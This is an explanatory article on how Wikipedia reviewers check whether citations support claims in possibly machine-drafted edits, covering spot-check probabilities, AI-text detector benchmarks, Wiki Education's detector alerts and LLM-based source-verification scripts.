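The local history supports both years, but it may be a poor source. If the author paid to have it printed, Wikipedia's policy would normally rule it out, unless other publishers had already issued the author's work on the subject. If an established press published it, it is probably good enough for an opening date. It would be much weaker support for a claim that the bridge is unsafe, which needs an engineering source. Wikipedia's featured article checklist, a guide to preparing articles for the site's highest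 quality grade, suggests checking the author's and publisher's records, the source's age, and whether it is an opinion piece.

Checking whether the source itself is reliable catches claims that accurately repeat something unreliable. This matters more now that a model may cite a web page that another model wrote. The claim may match the page perfectly, so a reviewer who only compared them would find nothing wrong. WikiProject AI Cleanup's guide treats machine-generated sources as unreliable.

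To judge whether the article gives a source fair weight, the reviewer has to read sources that the drafter didn't cite. Suppose one memoir attributes the widening to the flood, while a state highway report and two newspapers attribute it to heavier traffic. If the original sentence cited the memoir, it would pass every earlier check and still mislead readers. Wikipedia's policy requires articles to represent the views in reliable sources roughly in proportion to their prominence. Reviewers probably skip this extra reading more than any other step, because it has no natural end.

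Finally, the reviewer checks for copied wording, which takes little extra time while the book is open. Copied text always matches its source, so the more closely a sentence seemed to match in the earlier comparison, the more reason there is to check it for copying. If the article repeats the local historian's phrasing, the reviewer should rewrite it or turn it into a quotation. The bridge sentence passes, and after the full check it reads: "The bridge opened in 1932, and the county widened it in 1968."

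### What happened with 300 real edits

The Wikimedia researcher's sample shows how often such a check is possible in practice. To test whether software could compare a claim with its source, the researcher began with 300 English Wikipedia edits that appeared to add a reference, all made in VisualEditor in December 2025.

Eight of the edits had disappeared from the public record. Another 41 did not yield a claim paired with a web link. Of these, 20 cited something without a web address (such as a book), 13 seemed only to have moved an existing citation, and 8 had no clear claim, often because the citation was in a table. That left 251 pairs. The researcher's program retrieved a page for 192 of them, or 64% of the original 300. Most of the other sites refused the request, and a few never responded.

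Some of the 192 pages were also useless because they contained only a paywall notice or an abstract. A person could get more of the sources than the program, since many sites that block software open in an ordinary browser, and a library may have the books.

The researcher then read the sources for the first 51 pairs, with these approximate results:

| Result | Share of the 51 pairs |
|---|---|
| Source supports the whole claim | 30% |
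| Source supports part of it | 25% |
| Source does not support it | 25% |
| Source is not in English | 10% |
| Paywalled, broken or redirected | 10% |

When a source partly supported a claim, often only a minor detail was missing. The researcher translated the foreign-language sources and found roughly the same mix of results among them.

The 51 pairs all came from people with fewer than ten edits, because the researcher worked through the sample in order of experience. An editor who had compiled a separate set of claims found far fewer unsupported ones, and the researcher agreed that this result was probably more representative of Wikipedia as a whole. The sample also doesn't show how many of the newcomers used an LLM.

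These results also don't show that the newcomers did worse than people who write ordinary biographies. The July 2026 version of Walden and colleagues' study found no support for about 30% of claims, but it counted each small claim separately. If a sentence contains 4.5 claims and each independently has a 70% chance of support, the source will support the whole sentence only about 20% of the time. Claims in the same sentence probably tend to pass or fail together, which would raise that figure. The newcomers' 30% support rate is therefore within the range one might expect from ordinary Wikipedia text.

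### How reviewers ration their effort

Editors add too many citations for anyone to check each one fully. A researcher on Wikimedia Phabricator counted 78,460 edits that added a citation to English Wikipedia through VisualEditor in December 2025. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 13,000 hours, and ten minutes is optimistic for a sentence with four or five claims.

Scientific peer reviewers have the same problem. Fang and colleagues studied how they deal with it by interviewing 12 people who review papers on AI or human-computer interaction, then surveying 203 authors from two large conferences in those fields. About 88% of the survey respondents named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. Other obstacles were difficulty finding the exact statement (63%), mental effort (47%), unfamiliarity with the field (43%) and lack of access (40%).

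The interviewees checked the citations a paper's argument depended on, such as the earlier work it claimed to improve on, and skipped background citations if the text seemed reasonable. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which three to five were truly important. Survey respondents similarly reported checking citations for methods more thoroughly than those for background, and few said they checked nearly all citations to unfamiliar work.

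These habits are self-reported, and fewer than 5% of the authors invited to the survey completed it. Reviewers may well check less than they report, since they have little reason to understate their diligence.

Wikipedia's reviewers can sensibly copy the practice of checking the most consequential claims first, since a false accusation against a living person does more harm than a wrong date for a bridge. Skipping whatever seems reasonable is much riskier with machine-drafted text, which usually sounds reasonable. Background also matters more in an encyclopedia, where it makes up most of the article, than in a research paper.

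Several interviewees started by trusting an author's citations, and one said that finding a mistake would change their view of the paper. Wikipedia's good article reviewing guide similarly suggests checking about 10% of an article's sources, and at least five, then checking more if some have problems.

### What a spot check can find

The value of this procedure depends on how likely the first few checks are to reveal a problem. Suppose an article has 40 cited claims, of which 4 are unsupported, and a reviewer picks 5 claims at random. The first has a 36 in 40 chance of being sound. If it is, 35 of the remaining 39 claims are sound, and so on. The chance that all five are sound is:

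36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

The reviewer therefore has about a 43% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, and will more often than not see nothing wrong. In general, for N claims of which K are unsupported, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For an article with 40 cited claims, it gives these results:

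| Claims checked | 1 unsupported | 4 unsupported | 10 unsupported | 20 unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 43% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking five claims usually exposes the worst articles, such as those in Wiki Education's audit in which nearly every cited sentence failed, but it can easily miss the errors in an article that has only a few. Even an article with 17 unsupported claims out of 40 would pass all five checks about one time in twenty.

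Finding one error is also much easier than finding them all. With 20 checks, the reviewer is very likely to find at least one of the four unsupported claims but will on average find only two. Even with 36 checks, the reviewer would find all four only about 64% of the time. A spot check can help a reviewer decide whether to trust an article, but correcting all its errors requires checking nearly every claim.

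The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses claims at random and recognises every unsupported one. Real reviewers are likely to choose claims whose sources open with one click. If the errors are mostly in claims that cite books and paywalled papers, the chance of finding one will be lower than the figure in the table.

A reviewer can also do much better than random checking across the article if the errors are concentrated in one place. Suppose one person's edit added 10 of the 40 claims, including all four unsupported ones. Five random checks within that edit would find at least one unsupported claim about 98% of the time, compared with 43% across the whole article. Cleanup volunteers already work this way, according to 林. They start from a suspicious sentence, trace who added it, and look at that person's other recent additions.

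## Using AI-text detectors to choose what to check

Checking one person's edits together is efficient, but a reviewer first needs a reason to suspect that person, and fluent prose is no longer much of a guide. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the concern that quickly generated bogus content is a problem if editors can't delete it just as quickly. Reviewers therefore need a way to identify the edits most likely to be bad and check those first.

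Even a rough ranking can save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose 50 of a day's 500 new articles have serious sourcing problems, and reviewers have time to check 50 articles. If they choose at random, they will find about five of the bad ones. If they check the first 50 articles in a ranking and 25 of those are bad, they will find five times as many, even though half their checks find nothing serious.

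### What a detector takes in and returns

An AI-text detector scores how strongly a passage resembles machine-written text. In *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a detector flags a passage as machine-written if its score is at or above a set threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms (flags on human writing) but more misses (machine-written passages left unflagged). A reviewer who only wants to decide what to check first can ignore the threshold and start with the highest-scoring passages.

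Some detectors are trained on passages labelled as human-written or machine-written. Zero-shot detectors need no such training and instead apply a fixed test, such as measuring how predictable the wording is to a language model.

Neither kind of detector uses the cited sources. A detector would give the sentence about the bridge the same score whether or not the local history mentioned a flood. A flag is therefore useful to a reviewer only if machine-drafted text contains more unsupported claims than other text does.

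### Signs that editors look for

Editors also look for signs of AI text themselves. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* describes habits such as exaggerating a subject's importance, attributing opinions to unnamed experts, and listing the media outlets that have covered someone. An example of exaggeration is the claim that the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute marked "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics". Other signs are technical, such as the asterisks that chatbots use for bold type, which don't work on Wikipedia.

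Editors can search the whole encyclopedia for these signs. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide suggests searching for several phrases at once to reduce false alarms, preferably phrases that models overused in the same period. For example, "delve" and "stands as a testament" point to text from 2023 or early 2024. The list of phrases needs constant updating because newer models write differently. *Signs of AI writing* notes that older models such as GPT-4 tend to be more blatantly positive than newer ones.

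An editor can point to a sign of AI writing, such as a phrase chatbots often use, and let others judge it, which is harder with a detector's score. But people use these phrases too, since models learned them from human writing. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* explains that the advice is to look for a combination of signs before deciding that a chatbot wrote an article.

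*Signs of AI writing* also advises editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem. An editor who deletes "pivotal" and changes nothing else improves the prose but leaves any unsupported claims in place, and the next reviewer has one less reason to look for them.

An editor's behaviour can reveal more than the wording of their edits. An account that posts four long, fully referenced articles within ten minutes almost certainly didn't write them in that time. The person may have spent weeks preparing them offline, so the timing doesn't show that a model was used, but it is a good reason to check a few sources. This sign works in any language and doesn't depend on a model's style, but reviewers who rely on it will miss an editor who adds one machine-written paragraph a week.

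*Signs of AI writing* cites a 2025 preprint in which heavy users of LLMs were right about 90% of the time when judging whether text was machine-written, while people who rarely used them did only slightly better than chance. An experienced patroller who avoids chatbots may therefore be a poor judge of which articles a chatbot wrote.

### The reasons editors give

Editors who suspect a page can add a banner saying it may contain machine-generated text, and can give a reason. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected every use of this banner on English Wikipedia from October 2024 to September 2026. They found 11,882 tags on 11,780 pages. Editors gave reasons for 6,046 of the tags, nearly all from December 2025 onwards.

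Many of the reasons editors gave for suspecting AI writing were features of the text, such as its vocabulary, structure or errors. Other reasons concerned the content or the author, and some editors said little more than that the text seemed like AI. Editors also cited outside resources, including *Signs of AI writing* and detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero.

Morgenstern and colleagues compared these reasons with surveys of high school and college students in Vermont. The students tended to associate AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm, opinionated adjectives and a promotional tone. The researchers conclude that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting.

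If so, editors will sometimes blame a model for a human publicist's work. This matters to the person accused, but it does little harm when editors are choosing what to check, because a promotional article probably needs checking whoever wrote it. A machine-drafted article in a suitably dry tone is a bigger problem, since editors may not suspect it.

The reasons became less informative over time. In December 2025, roughly 80% cited a feature of the text, but by September 2026 fewer than 20% did. From July onwards, more than half of each month's reasons cited the AI noticeboard, where WikiProject AI Cleanup coordinates its work. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited it over the whole period, 1,475 contained only the link.

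The link may lead to a useful discussion of the person who added the text, but it doesn't show the next reviewer, who may be working months later, which sentences to check. The cleanup guide asks for a more helpful link, to the edit that added the suspicious passage.

The number of tags also overstates how many people agree about what looks machine-written. Although 797 editors placed tags, three of them placed about 70% of the tags. These three were also the first to give bare links as reasons, and other editors began doing so about two months later. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether a model had written the tagged pages, so their study can't show how often editors are right.

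### How accurate detectors are on real editing tasks

Earlier tests of detectors mostly used text from simple prompts such as "Write an article about machine learning." Wikipedia's drafters often want something narrower, so Quaremba and colleagues tested 12 detectors on four kinds of task:

- writing the opening paragraph of a new section, using material from a web search
- continuing a paragraph that a person had started
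- summarising an article to make its introduction
- rewriting biased text to make it neutral

Six models did these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The researchers paired each machine text with a human one, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

In a test on English text from GPT-4o, four ready-made detectors were each right more than 93% of the time when the model had written a whole article from a one-line prompt. On the editing tasks, their accuracy was between 47% and 73%.

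The researchers then trained two detectors on examples of each task and compared them with seven zero-shot detectors. The table gives the average accuracy of each group:

| Task | Trained, English | Trained, Portuguese | Trained, Vietnamese | Zero-shot, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a section | 87% | 83% | 86% | 59% |
| Continuing a paragraph | 85% | 86% | 88% | 53% |
| Summarising an article | 91% | 92% | 90% | 62% |
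| Neutralising a sentence | 64% | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| Neutralising a paragraph | 80% | not tested | not tested | 59% |

Training helped a great deal, and language made little difference to the trained detectors. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark from the same team, had similar results. Trained detectors averaged 78% accuracy and zero-shot detectors averaged 58% across four models and three tasks.

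#### Why editing tasks are harder

A model given source material or an article to summarise has less freedom than one given only a title, so its text is closer in style and meaning to what a person would have written. When a model continues someone's paragraph, the result also mixes human and machine wording, which weakens the statistical patterns that zero-shot detectors use.

When a model neutralises a sentence, it leaves the least AI-written text to detect. In the English sentences from the 2025 benchmark, Wikipedia's editors had on average deleted 14% of the words and added 7%. The models were shown examples of such edits and made similarly small changes, so most of the words in their versions were still written by humans. Length also affects accuracy, and the trained detectors were about 16 percentage points more accurate on neutralised English paragraphs than on single sentences.

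Detectors can also be less accurate when they are trained on a different kind of text from the kind they check. When Quaremba and colleagues trained a detector on whole articles generated from simple prompts, it relied heavily on superficial clues such as the symbols that mark section headings. Detectors trained on such text never exceeded 73% accuracy on the English editing tasks. A detector trained on the editing tasks averaged about 90% accuracy across both kinds of text.

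Even then, the training has to cover a mixture of tasks. When the researchers trained a detector on one English task and tested it on the others, its average accuracy ranged from 72% for summarisation down to roughly chance. The figures in the table are therefore somewhat higher than a patroller could expect, because those detectors were trained on examples of the same task, in the same language and from the same model, while a patroller doesn't know which model or prompt a drafter used.

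#### What the benchmarks leave out

The tests may be too hard for detectors in one respect. The researchers had the model write each opening paragraph using up to ten questions drawn from the human paragraph it was supposed to match. Someone drafting a real article with AI has no such paragraph to work from, so the resulting text may differ more from human writing.

The models are also old, and neither benchmark included Pangram or GPTZero, the commercial detectors that Wikipedia's editors mention. The cleanup guide says the best detectors, which usually cost money, are more than 95% accurate. The benchmarks neither confirm nor refute that figure for Wikipedia edits, but they show that a high score on whole articles is poor evidence of accuracy on a copyedited sentence.

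Both benchmarks also omit translation, a common use of LLMs on Wikipedia. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which 14 detectors were 96% accurate on human-written text but only 76% accurate on human-written text that software had translated into English. A detector may therefore flag a translated article only because it is a translation.

### How many new pages are machine-drafted

Detectors can also help estimate how common machine drafting is. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran GPTZero and an open-source detector, Binoculars, on new pages. They set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles in August 2024, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian.

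If the detectors also flagged 1% of the new human-written articles, about a fifth of the flags were wrong, and the correct flags covered about 4% of new articles. The true share of new articles containing machine text was probably higher, because detectors miss some of it. Binoculars did little better than chance on most of the English editing tasks that Quaremba and colleagues tested, so it may have mainly caught articles that people had generated entirely with AI.

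Later estimates put the share of machine-drafted new pages at about 20% in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. The rise since 2024 is large, but the small fall in early 2026 is hard to interpret because drafters may have used models less or detectors may have missed more machine-drafted text.

Editors have probably tagged only a minority of these pages. English Wikipedia gained around 500 articles a day, or about 365,000 over the two years that Morgenstern and colleagues studied. If just 10% were machine-drafted, that would be more than 36,000, about three times the number of tagged pages. The comparison is rough, since editors also tag older articles and delete some new ones without tagging them.

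### How many flags are correct

The share of machine-drafted pages affects how far a reviewer can trust a flag. Let p be the share of pages that are machine-drafted, d the share of those pages that get a flag, and a the share of human-written pages that get one by mistake. Then:

share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

The cleanup guide makes a mistake that this formula can correct. It takes the finding that heavy LLM users are right about 90% of the time and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time on both kinds of page and looks through 1,000 new articles, of which 5% are machine-drafted. The expert will flag 45 of the 50 machine-drafted articles, but also 95 of the 950 that people wrote:

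45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

About seven in ten flags would be wrong, rather than the guide's one in ten. If 20% of the articles were machine-drafted, as in late 2025, 31% of flags would be wrong. The guide's figure is right only if half of the pages the expert examines are machine-drafted.

That may be realistic for an editor who reads only pages found by searching for suspicious phrases. Similarly, a detector's flags will more often be correct if an editor runs it on articles that already look suspicious for some other reason, such as how quickly someone posted them, than if the editor runs it on everything. This works best when the two signs are independent, because a detector that reacts to "pivotal" adds little to a search for that word.

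Even if a detector were right every time it flagged text as AI-written, a reviewer would still have to open the sources to find out whether the text has errors and what they are.

### Wiki Education's alerts

Wiki Education has the best-documented system for using a detector this way. After using Pangram to select 178 articles for a 2025 audit, it began running participants' edits through the detector almost as soon as they were made. Its course software sends the text to Pangram, emails participants whose text is flagged, and creates tickets for staff to follow up.

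The system produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, according to Wiki Education. Of these, 314 (22%) were for live articles. Most came from practice pages, often during early exercises such as choosing an article or outlining planned additions. These alerts let staff explain the rules before participants had changed an article.

Some of Pangram's flags were false alarms. It had trouble with bibliographies, which mix sentences with formatted references, and with outlines made of headings and bullet points. Wiki Education stopped sending emails about those exercises and changed its software to extract the ordinary prose before testing it. In a few other cases, the flagged text apparently was machine-written, but the participant had copied it from an existing article to improve it.

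Pangram seems to produce few false alarms on ordinary prose. Researchers ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through it without giving it any dates, and it classified all of them as human. This is strong evidence for older student writing, but weaker evidence for students who now use software to polish their English. Wiki Education says that the smallest corrections from Grammarly, a writing assistant, never trigger a flag, but that its more advanced features do. Another limitation is that Pangram's maker provides the service free, though the researchers who ran this test included two from Princeton University.

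#### What happens after a flag

When a detector flags text in a live article, Wiki Education staff remove the text and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the passage that supports it. The text may return if the participant can do this; otherwise, staff ask them to keep it out of the encyclopedia. Staff do not treat a flag as proof that a model wrote the text.

This procedure avoids an argument about authorship that nobody can settle. Someone who wrote the text from sources should be able to find the passages again, so a false alarm takes some of their time but doesn't discredit their work. The person who added the claims also does much of the checking, though staff still have to confirm that the quotations are real.

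Wiki Education reports that flagged text is very likely to fail verification. It quotes Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, as saying at its September 2026 panel that text Pangram flags in student work fails the verifiability standard in some way "without exception". Most long passages written by people would probably fail in some way too, so without an equally strict check of unflagged student work, it is hard to know how much a flag improves a reviewer's chances of finding errors.

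#### Whether the alerts reduced machine drafting

Based on the trend in earlier terms, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of its participants to add machine-written text to live articles in autumn 2025. Pangram flagged text that only 5% of them added to live articles. Of the 6,357 new editors that term, 217 had more than one alert of any kind. In the student program, the flagged share of all content participants added peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after the alerts and training began.

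The timing suggests that the program worked, but it had no control group. Students' habits and the models also changed during the same period, and the 25% forecast assumes that an earlier rise would have continued. Wiki Education changed several things at once, so even if the program caused the whole fall, it isn't clear whether the emails or the new training did more.

Some of the fall in flags may also be due to newer models being harder to detect, rather than to less machine drafting. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram classifies as human. Checking a random sample of unflagged contributions against their sources wouldn't show whether a person or a machine wrote them, but it would give an estimate of how many unsupported claims the system misses.

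Wiki Education would like a larger version of its system to check every edit to Wikipedia, but the results might be worse. Its participants are newcomers who often add whole paragraphs, while many ordinary edits change only a few words, which gives a detector little text to analyze. If a smaller share of ordinary edits is AI-drafted, a larger share of the flags will also be wrong, even with the same detector.

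## Software that compares claims with their sources

Unlike AI-text detectors, which don't open sources, automated claim verification software fetches the page cited in a footnote and uses a language model to compare that page with the sentence. This could save reviewers a lot of time. Samwalton9-WMF, who studied the draft queue, told a colleague in early 2026 that checking references is among the slowest parts of review, especially when a draft has many sources, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

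### The usual steps, and where they fail

Most of these programs work in roughly the same way:

1. Find a footnote, the claim it is meant to support and the source's web address.
2. Download the source and strip out menus, legal notices and other clutter.
3. If the source is long, pick the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. Have a model label the claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
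5. Show the label to a person, ideally with the passage behind it.

Such a program would fail at the first step on the sentence about the small-town bridge, because its footnote cites a printed book. Citations with no web address were dropped from the Wikimedia researcher's sample of 300 edits for the same reason.

The program also needs a rule for how much text a footnote covers. The researcher's program takes the whole sentence. *AI Source Verification*, by Alaexis, describes a script for Wikipedia editors that takes only the text since the previous footnote. Suppose the bridge sentence had one footnote after "1932" and another at the end. The researcher's program would compare the whole sentence with each source and might find that neither supports all of it, even if each supports its own part. Alaexis's script would match the second source with the right words, "and the county widened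 it in 1968 after a flood", but those words don't show what "it" refers to. Giving the model the surrounding paragraph might help.

The program loses the most citations when downloading sources, because many sites block software or return only a paywall notice. Together with the earlier losses, this left the program unable to evaluate almost half of the citations in the sample. If the program treats a paywall notice as the source, it can also raise a false alarm, because the notice won't support any claim.

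A tool can download a source successfully and still miss the evidence. In early 2026, Alaexis's script kept only the first 12,000 characters of a source, or about 2,000 words, so the model never received the rest of a long report. Tools that select passages can also miss the evidence. They commonly run a quick search for text that resembles the claim, then have an LLM rank the best results. Walden and colleagues found that this kind of retrieval is still difficult, even for recent models that reason about which passages matter. Without the right passage, a model may correctly judge the text it receives and still give the claim the wrong label.

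The Wikimedia researcher tested the labelling step on 37 claims whose sources had downloaded properly, using gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model did well on unsupported claims but was too strict with supported ones, failing to accept five. In two cases, the source's publication date was missing from the text. In two others, the model did not accept the claim because it found no evidence for a minor detail, such as the singer Sabrina Carpenter being American. The fifth was a borderline case about whether a few examples count as "many". A better cleaning step would probably have fixed the two missing dates without changing the model.

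### Finding sentences that lack a footnote

Some software only looks for missing citations, which is easier because it doesn't need the sources. The system that Baigutanova and colleagues built for the Wikimedia Foundation predicts whether an uncited sentence needs a citation. They trained a small language model on 100,000 sentences from featured articles, Wikipedia's highest quality grade, in five languages. They assumed that sentences with a footnote needed one and that sentences without a footnote didn't. Along with each sentence, the model receives the section title and the sentences on either side.

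The version now in use correctly classified 67.6% of 30,000 sentences in ten languages, compared with about 50% for guessing. It flagged 74.3% of the sentences that had footnotes in the original articles, and 65.5% of the sentences it flagged had footnotes. Some of its apparent mistakes may be correct, because editors often use one footnote for several sentences, and the training data counts all but one of those sentences as needing no source.

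The best of four general-purpose LLMs scored only 56.6% on the same task. These were older models, chosen because the foundation might one day be able to run them itself. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) also found, across 18 languages, that small models trained for the task did substantially better than LLMs that only received instructions. Small models also need little computing power, which matters on a site as busy as Wikipedia. The foundation's model takes about 0.02 seconds per sentence on ordinary processors.

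The system gives each article a score:

reference need = flagged sentences / (flagged sentences + sentences with a footnote)

A lower score is better. An article with 30 cited sentences and 10 flagged ones would score 10/40, or 25%. The system skips sentences that have a footnote, partly to save time and partly because an editor has already decided that they need one. An article in which a chatbot had attached an invented source to every sentence would therefore get a perfect score of zero. The score is useful for finding old, unsourced text, but it will do little to find citations that don't support their claims.

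### Suggesting a better source

SIDE, a 2023 system by Fabio Petroni and colleagues, looked for citations that seemed unlikely to support their claims and searched the web for better ones. It too was trained on featured articles. The researchers tested it on featured articles that were not in its training data, and in nearly half of cases the source it ranked first was one the article already cited.

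The researchers also asked Wikipedia users to compare SIDE's suggestions with the existing citations. Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants* reports that 21% preferred SIDE's, 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference. Aleksandra Urman, a communication scientist at the University of Zurich, said users were twice as likely to prefer neither citation as to prefer SIDE's, so they would still have to look for a source themselves. Users with no preference, however, may have thought both sources were fine.

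Searching for a source to fit an existing sentence also carries a risk that better software won't remove. If the sentence is wrong, the web page that matches it best may have copied it from Wikipedia.

### Finding contradictions between articles

Software can also find errors without opening any outside source, by comparing Wikipedia's articles with one another. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave a birth date in 1902, which would make him 34. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system for finding such conflicts, and described it in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025). CLAIRE splits an article into separate facts, searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict them, and highlights suspicious claims with an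 explanation and links.

Eight experienced editors tested CLAIRE. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. Ordinary articles would have fewer to find, and probably a larger share of false alarms.

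Semnani and colleagues also ran CLAIRE on a random sample of 700 facts from across English Wikipedia, which gives a better idea of the false alarms. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, so almost half of the flags were wrong. The confirmed cases are 3.3% of the sample, but the true rate of contradictions is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some.

On a separate test set, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%. This means that, given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact picked at random, CLAIRE would rate the contradictory one as more suspicious about three times in four.

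Many false alarms came from missing context. CLAIRE mixed up people who shared a name, compared figures from different years, and flagged rounding as a contradiction. One editor complained that it treated "Georgian" and "Palladian" as incompatible descriptions of a building. Another wrote, "I didn't like how often the tool was wrong", and found each mistake annoying, even though flagging doubtful cases might be better in theory.

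When two statements contradict each other, at least one needs attention, but an editor still has to open the sources to find out which. CLAIRE can find an invented claim only if another article contradicts it. It might flag a wrong opening year for the bridge if the town's article gave the right one, but it would have nothing to compare with "after a flood" unless another article explained why the county widened the bridge.

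### Scripts for checking one footnote

Wikipedia editors have written their own source checkers. Phlsph7 describes an early one in *Source Verification AI Assistant*. The editor selects a sentence and pastes in the source's text, and an OpenAI model looks for sentences that support the claim. Alaexis's newer script, based on one by Polygnotus, usually fetches the source by itself. The editor clicks a footnote, chooses a model such as Claude, ChatGPT or a free open-source one, and gets a label with an explanation. For a book or a paywalled article, the editor can paste in the text.

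Alaexis estimates that the script catches about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. These figures come from Alaexis's own tests, which seem to have included only about 100 checks. If most of those citations were good, the 70% may be based on only a few bad ones. The choice of model also matters, but it is unclear how much. Alaexis first wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that open-source models were only slightly worse than Claude, but the script's page from March 2026 describes commercial models as significantly better than the free option.

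How far an editor can trust the script depends on how many bad citations there were to begin with, just as it does for an AI-text detector. The table assumes that the script catches 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags 15% of good ones:

| Share of citations that are bad | Share of flags that are correct | Share of unflagged citations that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% |
| 25% | 61% | 11% |
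| 50% | 82% | 26% |

Alaexis reports finding a real problem in roughly one in every 20 to 50 references. The first row is closest to that rate, so most flags will be false alarms. Walden and colleagues found a much higher rate of unsupported claims, but an editor probably counts only problems worth fixing.

The last row is closer to the worst machine-drafted articles, such as many of those in Wiki Education's audit. In that row, most flags would be correct, but a quarter of the citations that passed would still be bad. Reviewers can therefore be fairly relaxed about citations that the script passes in ordinary text, but not in unedited chatbot text.

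Other recent tests also produced many false alarms. When a Wikipedia editor had GPT-5 look for errors in a month of featured articles, 18 of its 56 suggestions were not confirmed, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*.

#### Who should see the results

Few people use these scripts. Alaexis's had 14 active users in spring 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation was then considering building something similar into Wikipedia, to prompt newcomers to fix a citation they had just added or to help patrollers choose which edits to check.

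The researcher estimated that the software could assess about 40,000 VisualEditor edits a month on English Wikipedia, or roughly one a minute. If 5% of those edits had a bad citation and the error rates matched those in the table, the software would correctly flag about 1,400 edits a month and wrongly flag about 5,700.

I would show the flags to patrollers first. A patroller who starts with flagged edits would find bad citations about four times as often as by choosing at random, and can dismiss a false alarm after a quick look. A newcomer may respond to the same false alarm by deleting a good citation or giving up editing. Alaexis, who also worries about discouraging new editors, has suggested a bot that tags doubtful citations or lists them on the article's discussion page. This would be gentler on newcomers, but at these rates it would leave thousands of mistaken tags for someone to remove.

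### Why the passage matters more than the verdict

If the local history were online, a program might wrongly label the bridge sentence "supported". A reviewer who doubted the label would have to repeat the whole check. If the program also showed the passage in which the historian gives the two years, the reviewer could see within seconds that it doesn't mention a flood, and would be much more likely to catch the mistake.

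A quotation is easy to check without another model, because ordinary software can search the source for the exact words. This will catch an invented quotation, but someone still has to read the quotation and the claim, because a real quotation may not support the claim.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) gives an example of how many errors this rule can catch. Its author had drafted criteria for judging models and required an exact quotation from the source, with its location, for every quantitative claim in them. Five of the first 15 claims failed. A source contradicted one, and the other four went further than the evidence. The author had read the papers and had no deadline, so people who haven't read their sources would probably do worse.

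Showing reviewers a passage from the source helps less when the program labels a claim "unsupported", because no single passage can prove that the claim appears nowhere in the source. The program can still show the closest passages it found and how much of the source it read. A reviewer should give little weight to an "unsupported" label if the program read only the first 2,000 words of a long report.

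A quotation can also mislead by leaving out context. For example, a program might quote the 1980 letter on addiction but cut the part limiting its finding to hospital patients. A link to the quoted passage in the source makes such omissions easier to notice. Phlsph7's script, which quotes passages, comes with a warning that it may miss supporting sentences or quote ones that don't support the claim.

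The case for showing the passage rests mostly on common sense. Semnani and colleagues gave editors explanations and links along with the flags. One editor said these made it very quick to confirm a real inconsistency, but the study didn't test flags alone.

### Whether a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

If one model can draft an article and another can check it, a tempting next step is to add a third, and let people read only what the models disagree about. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of the unsupported claims, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Then:

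share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each checker misses 30%, as Alaexis's script does, two checkers whose misses are independent would both miss 9%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss about 20%, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker would add nothing.

The errors of the drafting and checking models are probably somewhat correlated. Two models that receive the same downloaded text will both fail if the right passage is missing. Models also learn from much of the same writing, so a checking model may accept "after a flood" for the same reason the drafting model wrote it: the phrase is plausible. Alaexis's 70% may therefore be too optimistic for machine-drafted text.

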